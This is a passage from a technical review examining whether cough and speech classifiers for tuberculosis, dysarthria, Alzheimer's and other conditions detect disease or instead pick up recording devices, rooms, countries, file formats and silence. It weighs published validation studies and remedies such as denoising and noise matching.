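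In the doctoral thesis *Making cough count*, Zimmer (2025) ran all 11 models unchanged on coughs from 303 adults in Lima, Peru, 97 of whom had TB. Every model scored lower than it had in the competition. The competition winner still scored highest, but its ROC-AUC fell to 0.615, and the weakest model fell from 0.645 to 0.480. The published version, *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026), reports that scores fell from 0.689–0.743 to 0.480–0.615, but the first range leaves out the weakest model's 0.645. In Peru, only four of the 11 models had 95% confidence intervals entirely above 0.5.

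At a threshold that caught 90% of people with TB, the winning model's specificity was 35% in the competition and 24% in Peru. At the same sensitivity, the best chest X-ray program in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest X-ray algorithms for tuberculosis* (2026) had a specificity of 73.5%. The X-ray programs also performed unevenly across countries, but setting a separate threshold for each population reduced the problem. A new threshold would not fix the cough models in Peru, because their low ROC-AUCs mean that they are bad at ranking people with TB above people without it.

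Asking people how long they had been coughing would have worked better than analyzing the sound of their coughs. In Zimmer's data, 85% of people with TB had been coughing for more than about three weeks, compared with 42% of people without it. Those percentages give a ROC-AUC of 0.71 for a yes/no rule based on that answer alone.

### What the country alone predicts

Part of the fall in performance in Peru could have happened even if Peruvian coughs and phones were just like those in CODA. The share of CODA participants with TB ranged from 10% in India and the Philippines to 44% in Madagascar. A model that identified only the country of each recording, and ranked people by the TB rate among that country's participants, would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.68, based on Huddart and colleagues' counts for the seven countries. Ten of the 11 competition models scored between 0.689 and 0.743.

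In Peru, the country-only model would score 0.5 because everyone tested would be from the same country. A model that also used a true sign of TB would lose part of its score, as in the clinic example. This calculation shows how much the competition models could have gained by recognising countries, but it is not evidence that they did.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such information by passing the coughs through CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with written descriptions. They then compared groups of recordings using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar recordings are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups. Recordings from different collections barely overlapped. Within a collection, recordings from different devices or places were often far apart, while those of people with and without TB were often close together. A classifier could therefore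 easily pick up the device or place, though this alone does not show that one did.

For more direct evidence, they rebuilt the winning model as closely as they could and trained it on CODA coughs made on request. They balanced the training data so that people with and without TB counted equally overall, but left the differences between countries in place. They then averaged the model's predicted probability of TB in each country and compared it with the country's TB rate. Among people without TB, the average prediction rose by 1.20 percentage points for each percentage point in the country's rate, and a straight line accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). Among people with TB, the slope was 1.30 and the R² was 0.89.

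The regression seems to rest on only three countries. Zhang and colleagues restricted their CODA models to Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania, where staff had used a single phone model throughout, and they do not give a different number for this analysis. Three unrelated points would produce an R² of 0.95 or more about 14% of the time, so the R² is much weaker evidence than it looks. The slope of 1.20 is more informative. The TB rate was 16% in the Tanzanian data and 48% in the Malagasy data, so this slope means that the predicted probability of TB for a person without the disease is about 0.38 higher in Madagascar than in Tanzania. A single threshold could therefore label most people in Madagascar as ill and most people in Tanzania as healthy.

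In a more cautious version, they balanced the training data by country as well as TB status, changed the network, removed frequencies above 8 kHz and trimmed the sound around each cough. The slope fell to 0.33 in both groups, which leaves a difference of about 0.11 between Tanzania and Madagascar. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear which of them helped. The slope may also have fallen partly because the model was less confident, since predictions closer to the middle give a flatter line even if the model still recognises the country.

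### From one collection to another

Zhang and colleagues then trained models on each collection and tested them on the others without further tuning. They split the data by person and combined each person's coughs into one score. They tried older methods based on hand-designed features or CLAP as well as neural networks. The networks did slightly better, with these ROC-AUCs:

| Trained on | New people, same collection | Other collections |
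|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 0.76 | TBscreen on request 0.74; TBscreen spontaneous 0.63; CODA 0.58 |
| TBscreen, spontaneous coughs | 0.73 | Below 0.6 |
| CODA | 0.64 | Below 0.6 |

The scores within each collection are probably a little too high because the researchers also used them to choose their settings. This does not affect the scores on other collections.

The 0.74 stands out because a network trained in Zambia did almost as well in Kenya, on different devices, when both sets of coughs were made on request. The result is fragile because each device's recordings of requested coughs in Nairobi included only five or six people without TB. The Zambian network also did not work on CODA, even though those coughs were made on request too.

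### One cough, four devices

In the CODA data that Zhang and colleagues used, each country had its own phone. Recordings from Madagascar therefore differ from those from Tanzania in the phone, the room, the people and the TB rate, and no analysis of those recordings can show which of these differences a model relies on.

The Zambian recordings can isolate the effect of the device. When four devices record the same cough, the person, the illness and the background noise are the same in all four files. The sound reaching each device varies only slightly with its position, so almost all the difference between the files comes from the devices.

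The researchers trained a network on recordings from one device, then tested it on recordings of other people from each of the four devices. It generally did worse on devices it hadn't been trained on. The test participants and their coughs were largely the same across devices, so the drop is hard to attribute to differences between people.

Training on several phones helped, but the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. These are the ROC-AUCs on the audio recorder, which none of the networks had trained on:

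| Training phones | ROC-AUC on the recorder |
|---|---|
| Phone A (Pixel 3a) | 0.675 |
| Phone B (Galaxy A12) | 0.655 |
| Phone C (Galaxy A22) | 0.725 |
| All three | 0.732 |

Training on all three phones beat training on the average single phone by 0.047, but it beat training on the best one by only 0.007. The recorder data include about 34 people with TB, so a difference of 0.007 could easily be chance. When Zhang and colleagues limited the three-phone training set to no more coughs than one phone provides, it still beat the average single phone. Using several phones therefore helps a developer who does not know which phone is best, but these figures do not show that it works better than choosing a good single phone.

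A phone can work better than an expensive microphone. Phone C gave better results than the professional recorder, both on its own recordings and on those of other devices. Sharma and colleagues similarly got 0.83 from their phone and 0.73 from a high-end microphone in the same room. They suggest that the microphone picked up more background sound, and they had to discard more of its coughs because of distortion, which left less training data.

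The device also seems to explain only part of why the models fail in new countries. In the main analysis, the network trained on the three Zambian phones scored 0.76 on those phones, 0.72 on the Zambian recorder and 0.58 on CODA. Changing the device within Zambia lowered the score by about 0.04, while moving to CODA lowered it by about 0.18. CODA's phones might differ from the Zambian phones more than the recorder does, but the people, rooms and recording procedure changed too.

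### A higher score in Lusaka

A separate Zambian study, *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025), reported better results from 500 people recorded in foam-lined sheds at two Lusaka hospitals. Using coughs alone, its network separated people with TB from everyone else with a ROC-AUC of 0.852. The ROC-AUC was 0.801 when the comparison group included only patients with other respiratory diseases, who are harder to tell apart from people with TB. The network did almost as well on phone recordings as on studio microphones, but its training data included both, so this does not show how well it would work on an unfamiliar phone.

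The recording schedule was a possible confounder. Staff recorded 48% of the TB patients on days when they recorded only TB patients, so anything peculiar to those days could identify TB. Ma and colleagues trained and tested a network on the background sound between coughs, and it scored 0.699, so the background did differ between the groups. When they tested the cough-trained network on the background alone, it scored 0.586, and they concluded that any confounding was minimal.

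That conclusion goes further than the test allows. A network trained on coughs may do badly on stretches without a cough because they are unlike anything in its training data. It could still use background sound, or a change in the microphone's response, when a cough is present. Staff replaced a fabric cover over the microphone every day, which could have altered the recorded coughs slightly from day to day. Testing the network on whole days left out of training would be a better check. The study also had no external test, so its 0.852 should be compared with the 0.76 that Zhang and colleagues got within one collection, not with their scores across collections.

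### Do clinical questions transfer better?

Differences between patients could also make a model fail in a new country. To estimate their effect, Zhang and colleagues built a simple statistical model that used age, sex, smoking, HIV status, previous TB, cough duration, fever, weight loss and night sweats, but no sound. When trained on the Zambian participants, it scored 0.75 on others from Zambia, 0.65 on TBscreen and 0.66 on CODA.

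They argue that if population differences were the main problem, the clinical model should have failed too. Its scores stayed above chance on every collection, while many of the cough models' did not. But its score also fell by about 0.10 outside Zambia, so the populations clearly differed in ways that matter. Its advantage over the cough models is also uneven. Among models trained in Zambia, the clinical one was well ahead on CODA (0.66 against 0.58) but barely ahead on spontaneous coughs in Nairobi (0.65 against 0.63).

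Even the relationship between clinical variables and TB differed between places. Weight loss predicted TB in all three collections, but smoking raised the predicted risk in Zambia and lowered it in the other two. How long a patient had been coughing was very informative in Zambia but not in CODA, perhaps because CODA excluded everyone who had coughed for less than two weeks.

The comparison also cannot show that TB coughs sound the same everywhere. A fever means much the same in Nairobi and Hanoi, but the sound of a cough may vary with body size, other lung diseases and habits of coughing. Zhang and colleagues list these among the differences they could not separate from the effects of recording.

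### Why better algorithms have not fixed the problem

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by repeating coughs from the smaller groups until every combination of place, device and TB status had a similar number. In the balanced data, recognising a phone used in Madagascar no longer helps a model predict TB. But repeating coughs doesn't add new patients. Only about 14 of the 87 Tanzanian participants had TB, so the model trained repeatedly on coughs from the same few people. The researchers also dropped one Zambian clinic because it had only one TB patient.

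All the networks tested across collections had this balancing, and most still transferred poorly. Balancing removes the benefit of recognising a known device, but it does not train a model to detect TB on a device absent from its training data. The remaining problem is domain shift, a difference in conditions between the training data and the data the model is used on.

Domain-generalisation methods are meant to prevent these failures on new phones and in new countries. They train a model on several sources and encourage it to use patterns that hold in all of them, often by penalising features that reveal the source. The researchers tried several established methods and found no consistent improvement.

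The signs of TB in a cough appear weak compared with the effects of the recording device, and the available collections appear too small and unbalanced to separate the two. If a recording's source, such as the phone used, is linked to the disease, removing information about the source can also remove information about the disease. Suppose one phone recorded 90% of the people with TB and another recorded 90% of the people without it, with equal numbers in each group. Anyone who knew a person's TB status could then guess the phone correctly 90% of the time, so features that reveal nothing about the phone cannot fully reveal TB status.

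A more careful penalty can avoid this when the confounder is known and both groups include enough variety. In *An AI-Enabled Bias-Free Respiratory Disease Diagnosis Model Using Cough Audio*, Saeed, Ijaz and colleagues (2024) deliberately skewed COVID-19 training data by sex, age or smoking. They trained a second network to predict the confounder from the first network's features, using only uninfected people, and trained the first network to make that prediction harder. On balanced test sets, the method raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.2 percentage points over an ordinary network. But they knew every participant's sex, age and smoking status and had uninfected people of each kind to compare. They also made all the recordings on one phone model, so their results do not show whether the method can remove the effect of the phone.

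Penalising a classifier for recognising where a recording came from cannot make up for comparisons missing from the data. *CoughSense* (Vincent, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise five conditions and reported a balanced accuracy of 82.3%, which is the average across conditions of the share of recordings classified correctly. Training penalised the classifier for recognising whether a recording came from a clinical or a crowdsourced collection. But all the bronchitis and pneumonia coughs came from children at one hospital in Chengdu, China, and none of the healthy, COVID-19 or asthma coughs did. The classifier could have separated those two diseases from the other conditions by recognising the hospital or a child's cough. We cannot tell from the data whether it did, because they include no healthy children from that hospital.

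Pretraining on more respiratory sound has not solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested OPERA, a model pretrained on unlabelled coughs, breaths and other respiratory recordings, and it did no better than their other networks. They suggest that such models may learn the effects of the devices and procedures used in the few studies that supply their training data. The usual pretraining tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of a spectrogram, do not train a model to ignore the microphone's effect on a recording.

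For these reasons, they put more weight on data collection. They recommend either recording many people on many devices in many places, or using a few well-understood devices with a fixed procedure. In both cases, the recordings from each device and site need to include people with and without TB. Adding recordings from a new phone used only at one high-TB clinic would enlarge the dataset but give the model another shortcut.

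### People or phones?

Zimmer puts more emphasis on differences between populations and proposes country-specific models. A related COVID-19 study, *Cough acoustic analysis using artificial intelligence for COVID* (2026), supports that view. It compared coughs from 605 adults in Lima and Montreal and found large differences in acoustic features between the two cities. People with other respiratory diseases also received different COVID-19 scores in the two cities. In the thesis version, a model trained in Lima scored 0.71 there and about 0.5 in Montreal. The reverse test is less informative because the Montreal model scored only 0.53 in Montreal, so its score had little room to fall.

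The Peruvian TB test does not separate the two explanations, because both the people and the recordings changed. It enrolled people with a new cough, many for less than three weeks, and 12% had COVID-19. Participants held a Xiaomi phone about 30 cm from their mouths, much closer than the tripod-mounted phones in CODA. Zhang and colleagues call the two procedures closely matched. The app and the half-second clips did match, but the phone and its position did not. Recording the same Peruvian patients on CODA's phones, at CODA's distance, would separate the effects. Without that comparison, a model built for one country could still fail when its clinics buy new phones.

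The scores above 0.5 in new places suggest that coughs carry some information about who has TB, but they do not show that the information comes from the disease. In Peru, 68% of people with TB were men, compared with 50% of people without it. A model that only distinguished men's coughs from women's would score 0.59 there, close to the best model's 0.615.

Better evidence for a true sign of tuberculosis in coughs comes from Nairobi, where Sharma and colleagues recorded everyone in the same room with the same devices. On phone recordings, their classifier scored 0.86 for patients with more bacteria in their sputum and 0.69 for those with fewer. It also did better for patients with cavities in their lungs. The room and the phone cannot easily explain that pattern, but the comparison included only 45 TB patients, and the classifier worked best on those with the most advanced disease.

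## Why can some speech disorders be "detected" in silence?

In the Lusaka tuberculosis study, Ma and colleagues trained a network on the background sound between coughs, and it partly separated patients from everyone else. Other researchers have cut all the speech out of recordings and trained classifiers on the pauses that remained. Some of these classifiers identified almost every patient in one collection of speech from people with cerebral palsy and in another from people with Alzheimer's disease.

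A pause contains little information about how someone talks, so these classifiers probably learned to recognize the recording conditions. However, the results vary widely between collections of recordings, and segments that software labels as silence can include breaths and poorly articulated words.

### How the non-speech test works

In the *non-speech test*, researchers train and test a speech classifier only on the parts of recordings in which nobody speaks. They first have to find the speech. If a recording has a transcript that marks when each person starts and stops talking, they can use those times. They can also use forced alignment, in which speech-recognition software works out when each word of a known text occurs, or a voice-activity detector, which estimates the probability that each fraction of a second contains speech.

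Researchers cut the speech out of each recording and usually join the remaining pieces end to end. They train a classifier to predict each person's diagnosis from this audio, then test it on audio from other people. In the equation for a recording, y = (s ∗ r + n) ∗ d, the speech s is zero during a pause, so only the background noise n, as altered by the device d, remains. If the classifier still predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the two groups' recordings differ in something besides speech.

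Models such as wav2vec 2.0 combine information from the whole input, so if a recording is processed before it is cut up, the features for a pause can contain traces of the words on either side. Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* by cutting up the recordings first and passing each piece to the model separately. The same group has since released software for running the test, described in *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (2026).

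A high score means the pauses contain information about the diagnosis. A classifier trained on whole recordings might not use that information, since it can also learn from the speech.

### Dysarthria in two databases

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which damage to the brain or nerves impairs control of the muscles used for talking. In *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) examined two databases that many researchers had used to test dysarthria classifiers. Both were built to train speech-recognition software, which can benefit from varied recording conditions. UA-Speech has 15 people with cerebral palsy and 13 controls. TORGO is about half that size, and its patients have cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement.

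Schu and colleagues began by estimating each recording's signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power). In UA-Speech, the ratio averaged 3.7 dB for controls (speech about 2.3 times as powerful as the noise) and −7.6 dB for patients (noise nearly six times as powerful as the speech). In TORGO, it averaged 2.1 dB for controls and −4.0 dB for patients.

This gap could arise even if the rooms and microphones were the same. Someone who speaks quietly has a lower signal-to-noise ratio in the same room, and software may misjudge the ratio for unusual voices. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a study of automatic severity ratings, notes that disordered speech distributes its energy differently, so the estimated ratio can vary with the severity of the disorder itself.

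The non-speech test gives stronger evidence. Schu and colleagues found the speech by forced alignment, then trained seven types of classifier on the speech alone, the non-speech alone, and both together. They held out one speaker at a time and counted the percentage of speakers whom each classifier labelled correctly. These are the results for five of the seven:

| Classifier | UA-Speech: speech | UA-Speech: non-speech | TORGO: speech | TORGO: non-speech |
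|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 hand-designed features | 81.0% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| Summary of the spectrum's shape (48 features) | 81.0% | 100% | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Network trained on spectrograms | 95.2% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| Network that first compresses spectrograms | 98.8% | 100% | 71.1% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, left unchanged | 54.8% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

In UA-Speech, all seven classifiers did at least as well on non-speech as on speech, and in TORGO, six did. The exception, a retrained version of wav2vec 2.0, scored 60.0% on speech and 57.8% on non-speech, a difference of less than one speaker.

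Many of the differences in UA-Speech are also smaller than the 3.6 percentage points that one speaker accounts for. The non-speech lasted more than twice as long as the speech, which gave the classifiers more audio to use. But the extra length could not have produced a perfect score unless something in the non-speech distinguished the patients from the controls.

The results on complete recordings suggest that classifiers differ in how much they use a cue in the pauses. In TORGO, the network that first compresses spectrograms scored 71.1% on speech alone and 91.1% when the pauses were included. The 48-feature classifier scored 88.9% on the pauses alone but only 57.8% on the complete recordings.

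### Alzheimer's disease in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of speech for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its recordings date from the 1980s and were not intended for automatic acoustic analysis. Patients and healthy controls described the same drawing, the Cookie Theft, to an interviewer.

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu and colleagues used one recording from each of 168 patients and 99 controls. They removed the speech using the transcripts, joined the remaining silences, and retrained wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds of the joined silence. The model gave the correct diagnosis 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than with the full recordings and clearly more often than with the participants' speech alone.

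They ran the same tests on a Mandarin collection from a Shanghai hospital and on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two subsets of Pitt prepared for competitions. The organisers had balanced these subsets by age and sex, removed noise and evened out the volume. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common diagnosis, calculated from the number of people or recordings in each collection before the researchers dropped short recordings.

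| Recordings | Full recording | Participant's speech | Silence | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% | about 63% |
| Pitt, after Liu's noise reduction and level normalisation | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% | about 63% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% | about 59% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% | 50% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% | about 51% |

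In the Mandarin recordings, classifying from the silences worked no better than guessing, but that test had only 65 recordings. ADReSSo had 235, so its 61.3% result is hard to attribute to chance.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It predicted the participant's diagnosis correctly in 83.1% of cases in Pitt, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. Because the network was trained on participants, it more likely relied on background sound common to both voices than on any change in how interviewers talk to someone with dementia. If some interviewer clips came from sessions used in training, recognising those sessions would also have raised the score.

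Two other groups found a much weaker cue in the same corpus. Gauder and colleagues obtained the original versions of 158 ADReSSo recordings, and their classifiers performed close to chance on the parts without speech. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original and denoised versions of Pitt, and both sets of models scored similarly on new people. Liu and colleagues' accuracy on full recordings, by contrast, had dropped by 15 percentage points after denoising.

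Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. Both groups left their pretrained speech networks unchanged, while Liu and colleagues retrained theirs. When Schu and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 on the non-speech in UA-Speech, retraining raised its score from 58.3% to 97.6%. Gauder and colleagues also standardised the features of each recording, which could have removed steady differences in background noise. But retraining can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues reached 87.6% on the silences with hand-designed features and no neural network.

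### Traces of file formats

Differences in file compression, like differences in noise, can make a diagnosis detectable in pauses. Gauder and colleagues inspected the original ADReSSo files and found that 16 of the 77 control recordings, and none of the patients', used a different mode of mp3 compression, which left a recognisable trace between 14 and 16 kHz. A classifier that detected only this trace would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.60. Their highest average ROC-AUC from non-speech in any version of these recordings was 0.66, so compression could explain much of that result.

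They found a larger imbalance in a set of Spanish recordings from Chile. Of the 21 patients, 16 had files sampled 11,025 times a second, compared with two of the 18 controls. More than half of the controls had files with a type of compression that no patient's files had. The researchers reduced every file to the lowest sampling rate before training, but classifiers using only the non-speech still reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.75. They suggest that the original sampling rate was correlated with other properties of the recording device, which remained after the conversion.

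### Five collections, dataset by dataset

Jouaiti and Ma ran the test on five datasets with the same classifier and three sets of features. They report in their abstract that, across all the datasets, silence "frequently matched or exceeded full-audio performance". The table gives their weighted F1 scores, which are the averages of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. Each cell shows the score for the full recording, then the score for silence.

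| Collection | People | 6,373 hand-designed features | 88 hand-designed features | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO (dysarthria) | 15 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 275 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Neurovoz (Parkinson's) | 112 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's) | 37 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
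| UCLASS (recording site) | 128 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |

Classifiers did at least as well on silence as on the full recording in eight of these 15 comparisons. Three of the eight are from UCLASS, the stuttering collection in which the classifier had to identify the recording site, so they don't test disorder detection.

TORGO fits the claim best, since classifiers did better on silence than on speech with all three sets of features. But Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers, which in TORGO means three people, so a classifier that misjudged one of them would get about a third of the test wrong. Schu and colleagues' result for the same database is more reliable because they tested every speaker in turn.

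DAIC-WOZ consists of interviews with people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. Of the 275 participants, 209 did not meet the threshold for depression. A classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would have an F1 score of 0.86 for that class, 0 for the other, and a weighted score of about 0.66. Scores on the full recordings were 0.66, 0.75 and 0.74. The test set has about 55 people, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.74 corresponds to only four or five of them. Silence therefore scores about as well as the full recording here mainly because the classifier learned little from either.

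The full recordings also include the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie whom a person controls from another room. According to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), that person chooses Ellie's prompts from a fixed set of 191. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a study of the interview transcripts, found that her prompts, especially the mental health questions late in the interview, helped models tell depressed participants from the others. A classifier that uses her prompts could appear accurate without learning anything from the participant.

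**Neurovoz** is harder to interpret. Classifiers using hand-designed features scored well above chance on its silences, even though its creators say they recorded everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment. Either the conditions differed in ways they didn't notice, or the silences contained some sound from the participants. Denoising lowered the silence scores to 0.54, 0.48 and 0.62, which fits both explanations, because removing background noise can also remove quiet breaths.

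The results on **MDVR-KCL** contradict the claim. On the unprocessed recordings, silence did worse with every set of features, by 0.15 to 0.35, and scored only 0.46 with wav2vec 2.0. After denoising, silence scored 0.87 with the largest feature set, but 0.60 and 0.54 with the others. The test set had about seven people, so the 0.87 could easily be due to chance.

Jouaiti and Ma also tested the first second of each recording, which contained no detected speech in 85% of the TORGO files and 84% of the DAIC-WOZ files. Classification using only the first second often worked as well as classification using the full recording. This means little for Neurovoz, because 90% of its files contained speech in that second.

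### Loudness in TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values to find out which features their TORGO classifier was using. A Shapley value measures how much one feature contributes to a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. Of the 88 hand-designed features, those describing loudness had the highest values.

As with Parkinson's disease, loudness could be a sign of dysarthria or an effect of the microphone's position or gain. A Shapley value cannot show which, because it measures how the classifier uses loudness, not what caused the loudness.

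The researchers then scaled each TORGO recording by a constant so that all had the same root-mean-square level, a measure of average loudness. The score on silence was 0.92 afterwards, compared with 0.90 before, which suggests that loudness was not the only shortcut. The score on full recordings also barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83, but the classifier now relied mainly on variation in the voice's lowest resonance and in one measure of the spectrum's shape.

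Level normalisation can't remove every difference in background noise, because it multiplies speech and noise by the same number. This leaves the ratio between them and the shape of the noise spectrum unchanged. If researchers normalise the whole recording before removing the speech, the loudness of the pauses becomes a direct measure of how noisy the recording was.

### What "silence" can contain

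A voice-activity detector may label some speech as silence, and may do so more often for patients. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024), which describes a collection of disordered English speech, reports that standard detectors marked some recordings as empty although the person was talking, and that this affected some conditions more than others. A classifier tested only on the supposed silence in such data could detect the disorder from the missed speech.

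The detector's threshold affects how much speech is left in the silence. Jouaiti and Ma initially counted a stretch as speech only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.8, so anything less certain was treated as silence. Gauder and colleagues used 0.5 and found that their detector rarely missed speech. They also marked the speech in the Spanish recordings by hand and got very similar results on the remaining silence, so missed words can't explain the Spanish result.

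Breaths between phrases may also contain a true sign of dysarthria, because the disorder can affect the muscles used for breathing.

The length of the pauses can also matter. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) includes more frequent pauses among the candidate signs of cognitive impairment, and *Gammatonegram Representation for End-to-End Dysarthric Speech Processing Tasks* (2023) notes that people with dysarthria may pause even in the middle of a word. If researchers join the silences into one file, its length reveals the total pause time. Liu and colleagues prevented this by using only the first 35 seconds of each person's joined silence. But the joins can leave small clicks, and someone with many short pauses will have more clicks in 35 seconds than someone with a few long ones.

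Researchers can also reverse the experiment by removing the silence and checking whether the score drops. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), a competition to detect synthetic voices, did this with its test recordings. Trimming the silence from both ends made the fakes much harder to detect, so the systems had relied partly on that silence. The same check on a medical classifier would show whether it uses the pauses, but not whether it uses them to pick up the sound of the room or to measure hesitation.

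### When the silence gives nothing away

A near-chance score on the non-speech does not show that the speech is free of recording confounds. When s is zero in the equation, the room's response r also drops out, apart from the fading echo of the last word, so two groups recorded in rooms with different echoes could have identical pauses. Some microphone effects, such as distortion of loud sounds, also appear only when someone talks. For such reasons, Gauder and colleagues advise against trusting speech results from a dataset with uncontrolled recording conditions, even if its non-speech shows no sign of a confound.

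ADReSSo may be an example. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured reverberation in its recordings and found a significant difference between patients and controls in the training set but not in the test set. They could estimate reverberation from a network's features for speech, but hardly at all from its features for non-speech. Their measure depends on the rhythm of speech as well as the room, so the disease itself may have caused some of the difference.

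Kopar and colleagues also tested whether background sound affects a classifier when speech is present. They trained classifiers on ADReSSo, then added noise or artificial reverberation to the recordings without retraining the classifiers. In the most extreme comparison, which used features from an early layer of the network, noise changed 51% of the predictions and reverberation changed 8%. The original recordings of patients and controls did not differ significantly in noise level, so these results are stronger evidence that the classifiers are fragile than that they had learned to use noise as a shortcut.

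### Does denoising remove the cue?

Liu and colleagues' noise reduction seems at first to have solved the problem in Pitt. Their software estimated the level of steady noise in each frequency band and turned down any sound below it. They then scaled each recording to the same peak level. Accuracy on the silences fell from 98.9% to 63.1%, about what guessing the same class every time would achieve. In the Mandarin recordings, the same processing changed the scores by less than two percentage points, so it did not seem to destroy signs of the disease there.

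Other attempts have been less successful. The organisers of ADReSSo cleaned its recordings, but three groups still predicted the diagnosis from the non-speech better than chance. When Gauder and colleagues applied their own noise reduction to the original files, the wav2vec 2.0 score on non-speech went up. In the Spanish recordings, noise reduction alone did not help, but evening out the loudness beforehand brought the score closer to chance.

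Denoising can leave a cue behind because its errors depend on the noise it removes. Removing the hum of a fan leaves different traces in a recording than removing voices in a corridor. If the patients were recorded near the fan and the controls near the corridor, those traces still identify the groups.

In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with recordings of actors expressing four emotions. They gave each emotion a different background noise (a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria). On the clean recordings, a classifier recognised the emotion with 59.3% accuracy, averaged across the four. When they added noise at 10 dB, it scored 94.4% on new recordings with the same pairing of noise and emotion, but 28.2% on clean ones, where guessing would score 25%.

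They then cleaned the noisy recordings with one of two modern speech-enhancement networks before training. If cleaning had removed the shortcut, accuracy should have been no higher than the 59.3% from clean speech. But when they cleaned the test recordings with the same network, accuracy reached 85.4%, so the classifier was still detecting the noise or traces left by its removal. Real collections rarely pair every label with a single noise, so this experiment shows what can happen in a bad case.

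Denoising may also make a model less useful on other datasets. Sun and colleagues trained models on different versions of Pitt and tested them on the Lu corpus, an independent set of 56 recordings that uses the same drawing. The model trained on the original recordings had an F1 score of 0.745, and models trained on cleaned versions usually did worse. Applying the same denoiser to the training and test recordings recovered only part of the loss. Small differences mean little with 56 recordings. Still, a model that had learned only Pitt's background noise should have failed on Lu unless Lu had the same bias, so the model trained on the original recordings probably learned something about speech too.

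TalkBank, the archive that distributes the corpus, has both the original files and a set from which it removed the noise. Sun and colleagues found that many papers do not distinguish between them, so readers of older studies often can't tell which version the researchers used.

### Adding noise instead

Another remedy is to give both groups the same noise. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, add noise from the pauses in a patient's recording to a control's recording, and vice versa. They multiply the patient's noise by √(P_c/P_p), where P_c and P_p are the power of the control's and the patient's speech. Each noise then has the same strength relative to the speech in both recordings, so it no longer helps a classifier tell them apart.

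To test the method, they took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls and added a different noise to each group's recordings at 20 dB. Without the method, a neural network scored 99.9% on noisy recordings and 54.1% on clean ones. With it, the network scored 76.3% and 67.4%. Most of the remaining gap came from imperfect estimates of the noise. When the researchers used the exact noise they had added, the scores were 70.5% and 68.3%.

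In their later experiment with four emotions, Amiri and colleagues had to add the noise of all the other classes to each recording, because adding the noise of just one other class, chosen at random, left much of the shortcut in place. Adding all of them closed most of the gap between noisy and clean recordings, but accuracy stayed below the 59.3% from clean speech because every recording had become noisier.

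The method needs pauses that contain only noise, because any speech or breaths left in them by mistake would be copied from one group to the other. It also does not change room echo or the microphone's effect on the voice. Researchers who still have access to participants can avoid these problems by recording patients and controls in the same room, with the same equipment and on the same days.

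## How much of a voice biomarker is the speaker's age, sex or identity?

A *voice biomarker* is a measurement of the voice meant to indicate a disease. Even if researchers record patients and controls in the same room with the same equipment, the two groups may still differ in age, sex, accent or build, all of which affect the voice. If the patients are ten years older than the controls, for example, a model can do well by estimating age rather than detecting the disease. If each person supplies many recordings, a model can also do well by recognising individual speakers.

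### How voices and study groups differ

Men's vocal folds typically open and close about 120 times a second during speech and women's about 220 times, according to figures that Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026) cite in *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*. Listeners hear this rate as pitch.

Larger people tend to have longer vocal tracts and therefore lower resonances. The vocal tract (the throat and mouth) behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times the tube's length. That is about 500 Hz for a 17.5 cm tube and 600 Hz for a 14.5 cm tube. Accent also changes the resonances, because speakers with different accents put their tongues in different places for the same vowel. With age, the vocal folds atrophy, breath support weakens, and pitch changes and may become less steady.

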